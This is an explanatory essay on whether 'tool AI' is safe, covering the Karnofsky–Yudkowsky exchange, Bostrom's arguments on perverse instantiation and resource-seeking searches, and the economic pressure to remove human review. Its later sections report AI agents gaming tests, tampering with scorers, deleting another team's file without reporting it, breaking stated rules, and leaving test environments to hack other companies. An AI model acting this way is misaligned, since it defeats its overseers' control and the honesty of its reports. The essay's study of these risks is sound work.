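# Is tool AI safe? Bostrom's objection and the debate around it

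## Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Tool AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that works out information or plans, displays them, and leaves all action to people. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Software that shows a driver the fastest route is a tool, but it would be an agent if it also chose the route and drove the car. People disagreed from the start about whether a very capable tool would differ from an oracle, a system that only answers questions.

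The proposal responds to a fear about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do the whole range of human intellectual work, probably far better than people. In 2012, one of the few organisations working on this danger was the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Donors kept asking GiveWell, which evaluates charities, what it thought of the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute.

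Karnofsky first summarised the institute's argument. An AGI will likely have a utility function, a rule that scores states of the world, and will act to maximise the score. It will be intelligent enough to reshape the world, and people will not be able to stop it. Human values are a tiny part of what such a function could favour, so an AGI whose function was written without great care would in effect wipe out humanity. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, with goals reasonably in harmony with what humans want, before anyone built an AGI. Karnofsky objected that this argument assumes the AGI is an agent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed Karnofsky's alternative, tool AI, in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014) and argued that its safety may be illusory.

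### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

Karnofsky modeled tool AI on Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program has no goal that is served by the user following its route, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone. He thought every application he knew of worked essentially this way, or could easily be set up to. For example, IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well list its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

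In Karnofsky's general description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A along with its probable intermediate results and other high-scoring actions. Programmers can choose to display A instead of executing it wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows. Karnofsky called it "a category error" to describe such a tool as wanting something, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. He distinguished tools from oracles for the same reason, since he took oracles to be agents with their own utility functions, either confined in a box or carefully designed to want to be helpful.

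Karnofsky drew three conclusions from this, and they need different evidence. One is that tool AGI is possible. He based this on the record of existing software and on an intuition, which he did not hold with high confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before taking any.

Karnofsky also argued that a tool would be safer than an agent. He put the chance of disaster from a supposedly Friendly agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. With a tool, people can read the plan, reject it, adjust the program and run it again.

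Karnofsky's boldest conclusion is that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of AGI, since practically all software to date can run as one. This is a forecast about what people will build, and it could be wrong even if his safety claim were true.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a system that needs more information may have to act to get it. His tool would treat the data D as fixed and, if more data would help, display a proposal for collecting it. He added that developers could let the program skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. So even in the original proposal, human review is partly a testing stage, and he expected people to relax it.

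### The program in the 2011 emails

A year earlier Karnofsky had worked out the design in correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a "Google Maps AGI", which Karnofsky wrote out as a few lines of pseudocode. The program turns the user's request into a utility function U. It goes through every action a in a fixed list. For each, a prediction function f forecasts the outcome from the fixed data D, U scores the forecast, and the program keeps the action if it beats the best so far. At the end it reports the winner. In one line:

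`report the action a that maximises U(f(a, D))`

The reporting step breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions, as a map shows a route. Karnofsky thought that only f, the forecasting function, would have to exceed existing human and computer abilities, and he pictured it as forecasting the way humans do but on better hardware. He asked which function was the worrying one.

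Tallinn picked f, the prediction function. He argued that because the two had agreed to treat the system as a full AGI, f was "a rug" hiding every potential problem. He asked what guarantees that a machine with a better grasp of physics than ours would do no damage while working on a really hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of actions all the time without performing them, and that f was a formula for a computer to evaluate. He seems to be right about the program as written, since a calculation over fixed data does not reach outside the machine. But nobody could build that program, because no computer can go through all possible actions.

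Tallinn also worried that the tool could easily be turned into a genie, which carries out a command, or a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. This would take only a short "master" loop that queries the predictor for the best action and performs it. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the extension was probably easy and that the tool itself would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about a runaway program. His safety claim covers only what the software does unprompted, not what its owner does with it.

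Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a bet, with at least 99% confidence, that the first AGI would be a tool, would have no side effects and would not be used to create another class of AGI. Tallinn himself put the probability that all three would hold below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view but might be close enough for their purposes.

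### Yudkowsky's four missing parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had argued earlier that a question-answering AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because it must pick good answers out of a vast space of possible ones. Karnofsky quoted that passage in his essay and found it vague, because route planners also pick good answers and they run as tools. A forum member reposted this part of the essay as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

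Yudkowsky (2012) gave the fuller answer in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent, since the two would be much more alike internally than externally, but he did not call tools a mistake. He described four components of the pseudocode as "magical", a term of art for parts whose workings nobody has specified: the ones that understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find a plan without trying every action, and explain the result.

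Route planning shows why the planner matters. A standard method, A* search, keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the length so far and h is an estimate of the length remaining. If h never overestimates, the search finds the shortest route. This can be slow on a big map, so a common shortcut is weighted A*, which ranks partial routes by g + w × h, with w greater than 1. It usually finishes sooner, and the route it returns is at most w times as long as the shortest one.

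On a made-up map with two roads, the northern road takes 10 minutes to a junction and 40 more to the destination, 50 in all. The southern road takes 40 minutes to its junction and 20 more, 60 in all. The estimates of the remaining time are exact. A* compares 10 + 40 with 40 + 20 and returns the northern road. Setting w to 2 doubles the estimated time from each junction, so the comparison becomes 10 + 80 against 40 + 40. The search goes south, reaches the destination at 60, which is below 90, and stops. The answer changes even though the map, the goal and the forecasts are the same.

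An extra ten minutes does no harm, and weighted A* comes with a bound on the loss. No comparable bound exists for "find a cure for this disease". Yudkowsky argued that the plan for such a task will depend on both the utility function and which plans are easy for the search to invent, so inspecting the goal does not reveal which plan will appear. Bostrom later located both of his failure points in searches of this kind. Yudkowsky also used Rubik's Cube to argue against the idea that a tool could simply forecast as humans do, on faster hardware. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of moves does, yet it took some 30 years of mathematics and computing from the first work on the problem to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. People did it by inventing an algorithm very different from the way they naturally plan. A tool that is to outdo them must be able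 to do original research and write its own code.

Explaining the program's recommendations is another problem. When Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the true explanation is a tree of billions of positions. A user who tires of taking answers on faith might tell the program to prefer plans that people can understand. The program then has to score explanations, and Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter to show how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true.

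Changing the scoring rule replaces one problem with another. If the program scores how good the outcome is and ignores accuracy, a useful falsehood can score highest. If it scores the user's happiness, the search favours whatever persuades the user to take drugs. This can happen without any wish to deceive, because each program can raise its score through the reader's reaction.

Karnofsky answered in the comments under the reply that the display should be kept out of the optimisation altogether. His test case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. He proposed computing AIXI's policy, using a fixed procedure with no utility function to print it and answer questions about it, and carrying it out by other means only once it looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI models the world with every possible program at once, so there is nothing readable to print. He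 also doubted that any fixed procedure could describe a plan's effects. If a plan gets a grandmother out of a burning house but leaves her music collection behind, a program with no record that she values the music may not list its loss as an effect. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not work the way people think either, yet its interface makes its predictions clear. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a blend of 107 algorithms for recommending films. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for seeing why it recommended what it did, but neither man had checked, and the exchange ended there.

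Yudkowsky had plainer evidence against the claim that software is a tool by default, since most code acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without consulting anyone. Software that does consult people is easier to notice because they interact with it. Designers include a human where the advice is worth the trouble, and in his view it more often isn't.

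### Small tools, long lists

Several forum commenters thought Yudkowsky had changed the subject. One wrote that the space of possible tools is vast and that his argument applied only to tools powerful enough to do their own computer science, which Google Maps is not. Another saw nothing mysterious in A*, and argued that if a planner is restricted to a small world its makers understand, such as roads or the placing of products on shelves, they can test it until they trust it. Both points hold for such planners, but they give less support to Karnofsky, who told Tallinn he was proposing an AGI in tool form. Much of a narrow planner's safety comes from its narrowness, and only part comes from not carrying out its own plans.

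In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong accepted the full proposal for the sake of argument and considered what the tool's user would see. Suppose someone asks for a plan to prevent human suffering. Ideally, the tool lists "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", and the user picks the cure. Armstrong expected pages of ways to kill everyone, then pages of ways to lobotomise everyone, with the good plan far down the list or missing. A user could at least learn from such a list and adjust the program. But real plans would not state their outcomes so plainly. They would read like instructions to fund this laboratory and email that politician, so the user would depend on the tool's summary. The rule for a good summary then serves the same purpose as the Friendly utility function in an agent, and is about as hard to write. People cannot choose that rule by comparing sample summaries,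 because they do not know what the samples summarise.

His next argument applies even if the display has no flaws. People carry out a tool's plans, and they stop when a plan starts to look monstrous. A plan that they would abandon halfway achieves nothing, so it scores badly. The plans that score well are those that nobody will want to stop, at least until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent.

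Commenters objected that Yudkowsky assumed the machine's workings would be opaque. A spam filter based on word probabilities, for example, sorts mail faster than any person, yet engineers know why it works and what to adjust. Others answered that most methods then in use were already harder to understand than that. A more useful reply was to distinguish a program that reports which plans would score highly if people carried them out from one that picks whatever output will itself lead to a high score. Karnofsky's pseudocode describes the first kind, and Yudkowsky's cure example describes the second. Armstrong's example of a plan abandoned halfway shows how hard it is to keep the two apart, because a competent forecast of what happens when people follow a plan has to include how they will react to it.

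### What Karnofsky changed

Karnofsky once guessed that AI experts ignored the institute because they had good counterarguments, with the tool–agent distinction a strong candidate. Karnofsky (2016) withdrew that guess in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, after concluding that no established field had the relevant expertise. The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that he saw no AI researcher use his distinction against Bostrom's book. This made him doubt that the distinction was important, though the lack of such responses is evidence about researchers more than about tool AI.

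His technical reasons carry more weight. It seemed to him that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, an effective agent may be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed together to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to get. Both points weaken the claim that a tool AGI is feasible, and so also the forecast that AGI would take that form by default. People were trying to score that forecast by April 2023, when *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* appeared. In 2016 he wrote that the tool approach still had some potential, and that he saw a greater risk of its proving infeasible. He did not say that a tool, if built, would be no safer than an agent.

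## How a powerful search can go wrong inside a tool

Karnofsky's main evidence for tool AI was ordinary software, which does useful work without wanting anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that this evidence applies to superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence. He treated tools as one of four types of system.

| Type | What it is | Can people confine it? |
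|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A system that answers questions | Yes, by all the standard methods |
| Genie | A system that carries out a command, then waits for the next | Partly, for example inside a sealed space |
| Sovereign | A system with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad aims in the world | No |
| Tool | A system whose makers did not design it to show goal-directed behaviour | Perhaps, depending on the design |

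Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ less than they seem to. A user can ask an oracle how to get something done and receive step-by-step instructions, or even the source code of a genie. A genie that can predict its user's next command gains little by waiting for it, so it is much like a sovereign. A new command won't stop a genie if carrying out the old one has become its final goal. Bostrom concluded that the three types differ mainly in the precautions people can take with them. An oracle looks safest by that measure, though it gives its operator great power.

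Tools fit awkwardly into this scheme because Bostrom defined them by what they lack. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book, suggested placing all four types on two scales: how far a system acts on preferences, and how much say people keep in what it does. A program that read scientific papers and wrote accurate popular books would be a tool with hardly any supervision, although people usually picture a tool with someone in charge of it. Bostrom's objection concerns the first scale, since he argued that goal-directed behaviour can appear in a system that nobody designed to have it.

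### Why ordinary software is safe

Supporters of tool AI want software that simply does what its programmers told it to. Bostrom pointed out that all software, including agents, does this in a trivial sense, because its code determines its behaviour. If the phrase means that software does what its programmers intended, ordinary programs very often fail. Their failures can do serious damage, but none has threatened humanity, because the programs can do so little. If ordinary software is safe because it is weak rather than because it is reliable, it is a poor model for a safe superintelligence.

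Bostrom thought it infeasible to avoid this problem by keeping every program weak and writing a great many of them. A modern economy has an enormous range of tasks, and some would change before programmers had finished covering them. Software that could learn new tasks by itself, and identify tasks worth doing, would have a great advantage, but it would need general intelligence, the ability to learn, reason and plan across many fields. Software development would be one of the most valuable tasks to automate, and a program that could do it well might also rapidly improve itself.

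Bostrom considers whether a generally intelligent program could be as passive as a spreadsheet by looking at how people write software. In classical programming, someone works out how to do a task and writes down the steps. When nobody knows the steps, programmers leave part of the work to the program. The makers of a spam filter may choose which features of a message count and let the program adjust their weights. In a more advanced filter, they let the program discover the features too. In the extreme case, the programmer writes only a success criterion, a formal test that a solution must pass, and the program searches until it finds a solution that passes. It then carries out the solution or, if it is an oracle or a tool, displays it.

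Simple versions of this method were common in 2014, and Bostrom considered them harmless. He expected danger only when the search became powerful and general enough to amount to general intelligence. For example, a hospital manager might ask for a plan that will bring recorded infections down to zero. A weak search that varies existing practice may suggest better ventilation. A stronger search covers many more plans, including one to stop testing patients, which meets the criterion at once and costs nothing. The weak search uses the same faulty criterion but never reaches a plan that exposes the fault.

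### Solutions that nobody intended

Bostrom called such a result a perverse instantiation, meaning that it meets the stated goal in a way the people who set the goal never intended. His extreme example is a system that turns the planet into paperclips because that was the first idea it found that met its criterion. This can happen even if the system isn't maximising anything. A genie or sovereign would carry out the idea itself, while a tool needs a person to follow the plan or build the technology, but the harm is the same if they do.

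For evidence, Bostrom turned to evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, keep those that score best, and vary and recombine them. His most striking case comes from Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. He gave the algorithm ten transistors but no capacitor, the component that normally sets the timing. A computer set up each candidate on a real circuit board and measured its output for two thousandths of a second. If the frequency was above 60 cycles a second, the score was:

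`a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)`

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample. The ratio reaches 1 when the frequency is perfectly steady, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The a at the front rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell knew this and included it because transistors almost never begin to oscillate by chance, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the algorithm no early improvements to select.

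Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by acting as radio receivers. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial, and the circuits amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals stayed steady just long enough to earn a good score.

Bostrom's retelling departs from Bird and Layzell's account in two places. He wrote that the radio produced the desired oscillation, but they describe a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Their version supports his argument better, because the circuit passed the test without doing the job. He also wrote that some circuits "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them. According to Bird and Layzell, those circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope because they used it as an electrical path to ground, not because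 they detected monitoring.

Bostrom found the same pattern in living things. Experimenters who bred flour beetles for smaller populations got beetles that laid fewer eggs and developed more slowly, as expected, but also ate each other more. None of these results was dangerous, and an oscilloscope was enough to reveal the problem with the radio.

### Whether the user would notice

A natural reply is that a tool's user would notice a bad result and throw it away, as Layzell did. Bostrom answered in an endnote that anything able to catch bad plans in general would itself have to be trusted. A program that checks plans may need a rule as hard to write as Armstrong's rule for a good summary, while a human checker would have to foresee the effects of a plan that no human could have devised.

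Layzell's working oscillators show how little even an expert can learn from a design. The real circuits oscillated, but a simulation did not, although it included all the stray capacitance he expected. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. He could find out whether a circuit worked only by testing it on the bench, and a plan with large, irreversible effects can't be tested that way.

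Previewing the outcome might help. Bostrom imagined a genie that describes the likely outcome of a command and asks for confirmation. Grace doubted that this would protect a user whose genie misunderstood their values. The genie has to summarise a large and complicated future, and it would not know which details the user would object to. A preview helps most when the system has identified a feature of the outcome that might bother the user.

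These are good reasons not to rely on review alone, but they do not show that review is useless. If a user rejects nine of ten bad plans, the tool does less harm than an agent that carries out all ten, unless the plan the user accepts is catastrophic. Bostrom's answer is therefore strongest for the largest plans and fairly weak for everyday ones.

A week after her note on previews, Grace questioned the assumption that a powerful tool must search for effects. She imagined a tool that takes a user's plan and describes its main consequences. Its makers would select its outputs for accuracy, regardless of what those outputs led people to do. The tool might not search in the usual sense, since it could transform the input into an answer without comparing many candidates. Much of Bostrom's argument would not apply to such a tool, but the user would have to supply the plans, and an accurate description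 could still omit an important consequence.

Grace's other reply, about deception, uses the distinction earlier commenters had drawn between searching for good plans and searching for messages that work on the reader. If a tool scores each plan as though people will carry it out, a productive plan that sounds appalling outranks a milder one that people would accept, so disguising a plan would not raise its score. Grace conceded that the user might still miss a perverse result hidden in the instructions. A plan may be hard to understand even if nothing was done to disguise it.

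A search for plans may favour those that put the AI in charge, even if the tool isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong (2014) noted that the best plan makes the most effective use of its owner's resources, which include the AI itself. He had argued in *Tools versus agents* that plans will also score higher if they bring people back to the AI for more advice. This can happen even if the tool has no preferences. A user could forbid such plans, but would then have to reject the ones that score best.

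### Searches that plan their own work

The other danger Bostrom described arises before the tool has displayed anything. A sophisticated search needs a working plan for where to look first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to divide its computing time. The program chooses this plan by a criterion of its own, such as a high enough chance of finding a solution in the time allowed. More computing power would raise that chance, and so would removing anyone who might interrupt the search. A capable enough program could therefore choose a plan that begins with acquiring computers and getting rid of people, even if the user had asked a harmless question.

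This scenario requires a program that can act on its working plan. Karnofsky's tool calculated over fixed data and then displayed a result, so it could have found such a plan but not carried it out. A tool that can fetch data or run code while it prepares an answer has a way to act. Bostrom allowed for this difference when he wrote that confinement might work for tools, depending on how people build them. For a tool that cannot reach outside its own machine, this part of his argument is much weaker than the part about perverse instantiation.

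Whether people can follow the search also matters. A member of Grace's reading group gave the example of a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that meet a list of conditions. Someone who pauses it halfway can predict its next steps exactly without knowing what answer it will reach. The member suspected that only opaque searches, such as those using neural networks, could give rise to an agent. The most capable AI systems are now neural networks.

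### What current models do

Bostrom thought that a program would need an understanding of the world about as rich as a normal adult's to conceive of a plan to take it over. In 2014 this was far out of reach. Today's language models have much of that general knowledge, and they interpret ordinary requests far better than a literal optimiser, which might recommend death as the cheapest way to get rid of a disease.

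AI agents still game tests, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

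OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. That gap is far too wide to be noise, but small differences between the models that cheated least mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Astra is also one of the most capable models available, so cheating does not simply rise with ability, and developers can evidently reduce it.

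Misunderstanding does not explain the cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for rule-breaking in cybersecurity tests without prompting any model to cheat, and treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Bostrom's argument requires only that a system can meet its criterion without doing what people wanted, as happened here, even if it reads its instructions correctly.

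The wording of the criterion matters too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated in the same way. This is a problem for Karnofsky's hope that people could reject a bad plan and run the program again, at least where the program can see its earlier attempts.

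Outside the laboratory, people complain more often about agents doing too much than about agents gaming tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking, and rated 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and people rarely post about agents that behaved well, so these figures can't show how often agents fail. More seriously, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that some of their agents left test environments and hacked into other companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

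All of this evidence comes from agents, and only part of it carries over to tools. A system that only displays text cannot delete another team's file or tamper with a scorer, but it can display code that passes every test without doing the job. A programmer who copies that code gets the same faulty program that an agent would have installed. The tests on agents don't measure how often models would produce such code when the context makes clear that a person will read it first.

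The problem may also arise in tools that never act, because training is itself a search that adjusts a network until its outputs score well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that training rewards models for cheating in ways they can get away with, so developers get models that cheat without asking for them. If graders score a tool's answers, the tool can learn to give answers that please graders. Bostrom allowed for this, since he expected powerful searches in the development of a superintelligence as well as in its operation. The same page claims that models become more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. The tracker does not test that claim, because every system in its reward-hacking benchmark was already working as an agent.

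### Should people build agents on purpose?

Bostrom concluded that it may be better to build an agent deliberately if a powerful search might produce agent-like behaviour by accident. He had in mind a design that clearly separates the system's values from its beliefs. People could not foresee everything the system would come to believe, but they would know where to find its final values, which are the criteria it would use to judge any plan. But he wrote that finding the safest type of system would take further research.

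Bostrom's advice depends on a system having a separate part that holds its values, and current systems have no such part. A language model is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted together. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to reach. A developer can write a readable goal into a model's instructions, but the model may not follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules that were written in plain words. A developer who follows Bostrom's advice today therefore gives up the protection of a system that cannot act, but gets no inspectable values in return.

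Better inspection methods could change this. Lindsey reported more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such methods, though his team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. But these methods would work both on a network that only answers questions and on one that acts, so improving them would not by itself be a reason to prefer the agent.

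## Why users let tools act on their own

A safe tool protects people only while its users keep carrying out its plans themselves. Bostrom's section on tools does not argue that competition will make them stop. A few pages earlier, he compared a genie with an oracle that supplies a blueprint for people to follow, and judged the speed and convenience of bypassing people "hardly worth the loss" of stronger confinement. That is sensible advice for a project that weighs the risk to everyone, but a company may choose differently if it gets all of the extra speed and bears only a small part of the risk.

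Grace raised this problem when her reading group reached the chapter in December 2014. She wrote in *Superintelligence 15* that checking in with an AI once a day might be a small burden, but that requiring a person to understand every decision about its internal resources would slow it down enormously. Even a disadvantage that is small compared with a catastrophe could leave supervised systems unable to compete, especially if the supervision mostly guards against unlikely disasters. A week later, in *Superintelligence 16*, she noted that if people are slow or scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate every part of a decision. One reader replied that people are fast at some things, and that early AGIs would need too much computing power to be cheap or plentiful.

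The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave the fullest version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised). Gwern argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools and worth more to their users. Eric Drexler later forecast that narrow tools would instead outcompete agents economically.

### The slowest step

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up:

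`S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)`

In this formula, p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. Suppose an AI works on a job for 30 minutes and a person then reviews it for 30 minutes. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 18 seconds, but the whole job still takes 30 minutes and 18 seconds. With p = 0.5 and s = 100, S is 1 / 0.505, or about 1.98, and it stays below 2 however fast the AI gets.

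Meanwhile, users have more speed to gain by dropping the reviewer. Before the improvement, skipping the review would have cut the job from 60 minutes to 30, only doubling the speed. Afterwards, it cuts the job from just over 30 minutes to 18 seconds, making it 101 times faster.

Gwern's example was high-frequency trading. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision, a firm that keeps it can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, which he called a crippling disadvantage. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that trading programs, like most software, act without waiting for human approval. Gwern added that this makes their failures hard to stop, because no profitable firm can keep many people in the loop when something goes wrong.

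A human reviewer can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the game to the program and picking among its suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People who rarely make the decisions also lose the skill to check them, as drivers do when they always follow satellite navigation.

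These examples come from fields where speed is decisive or where the program clearly outperforms the person. Elsewhere, a firm can save time without removing people altogether. If the reviewer in the earlier example checks one job in ten, the average job takes 3.3 minutes, about 18 times faster than at the start. But a job containing a disastrous plan would then go unchecked nine times out of ten. Spot checks work badly for the rare, irreversible mistakes that worried Bostrom, though they work well for frequent ones that people can repair.

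### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's second argument is that a system becomes more intelligent when it can choose what to compute, what to learn from and what to try. He cited a 2010 survey by Burr Settles to show how large the gain can be on a toy problem. The example of finding a threshold on a line shows how the gain arises.

Suppose a program must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, where points below the threshold are labeled "no" and points above it are labeled "yes". If the program gets labels for random points, the gap around the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels, so it needs on the order of 1,000 labels. If it can choose the points, it can start with 0.5, use the label to determine which half contains the threshold, and then test the middle of that half. Each label halves the gap, so ten labels reduce it to 1/1,024.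 For an allowed error of ε, choosing the points reduces the number of labels needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The gain is usually smaller in practice, because labels can be wrong and categories rarely divide at a single point.

The program in this example doesn't need to act without permission. It could display each question and wait for a person to supply the label, much as Karnofsky's tool would display a proposal for collecting more data. Answering ten questions is far less work than labelling 1,000 points. But when a system learns from millions of choices, each choice depends on earlier results, so nobody can approve them all in one batch and the reviewer is again the slowest step.

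To learn some skills, a program almost has to choose its own actions. Gwern described a robot arm that has to learn to grip an object. A program that only studied a record of random arm movements would find almost no successful grips to imitate, but one that can try its best idea and then vary it can make progress. Records of experts have a different gap, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A Go program trained only on human games may respond badly to a move so poor that no human in its data ever played it. Gwern concluded that a tool could be safe in the sense that it isn't an agent, yet dangerous because it fails outside routine use.

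His best-known case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict human moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. This is good evidence that acting helps a system learn, but weaker evidence that people must let the finished system act, since AlphaGo practised on a simulated board and could afterwards have recommended moves to a human player. Karnofsky's proposal concerns how people use a finished system and does not forbid this kind of training.

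### What the proof leaves out

Gwern also gave what he called a trivial proof that agents can match or beat tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can limit itself to communicating, and it can do better when taking actions helps.

This is correct for the best possible agent, since adding options cannot lower the best achievable score. But a particular agent may not reach that score. Gwern noted that it needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must plan far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He also conceded that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and sometimes learn less from each piece of data. A tool may therefore do better when resources are limited.

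The proof also does not address safety. An agent's extra options include harmful ones, and a score that counts only completed tasks does not penalise the harm. In Gray Swan's tests, an agent deleted another team's file. A tool could only have recommended the deletion, and someone would have had a chance to check whose file it was.

Much depends on what counts as an action, and Gwern used the term broadly. He included attention, which gives more weight to some parts of a neural network's input than to others, as well as a network's choice of how long to keep computing and automated choices of training data and network design. He thought that many layers, rather than a sharp boundary, separate an algorithm from its environment, and that a system can do more when it controls more of them.

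That stretches "agency" well beyond what makes AI dangerous, though it may be a good account of intelligence. A translation program gains no power over the world when it attends to the verb at the end of a sentence. A* search also chooses which route to extend next, yet Karnofsky called a route planner a tool. Internal choices become dangerous when their effects reach outside the calculation, as in Bostrom's example of a search that plans to acquire more computers. A tool can therefore have many of the advantages on Gwern's list, but it has to give up the chance to gather new data and try things in the world, or wait for a person to provide it.

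A system can also affect the world through its users. Gwern pointed to YouTube, which switched from predicting the next video a person would watch to using reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained that it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering familiar content. The system still only displays suggestions for people to click, but it is now trained to find suggestions that affect them in rewarded ways, which is the kind of search that earlier critics of tool AI feared.

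Gwern made a similar argument about Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool. Drivers follow its routes, their driving changes the traffic, and their phones send the results back to Google. He assumed that Google also tests versions of the app on users to increase usage, and he called this arrangement a "secret agent". The feedback is real, but he offered no evidence that the route planner itself selects routes for their effect on usage. If Google's staff make those choices, the agent is the company rather than the route planner. YouTube is a stronger example because the system's training rewards its effects on people.

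### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how programmers' daily decisions about how much freedom to give an AI change with experience. The study covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
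|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code runs with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

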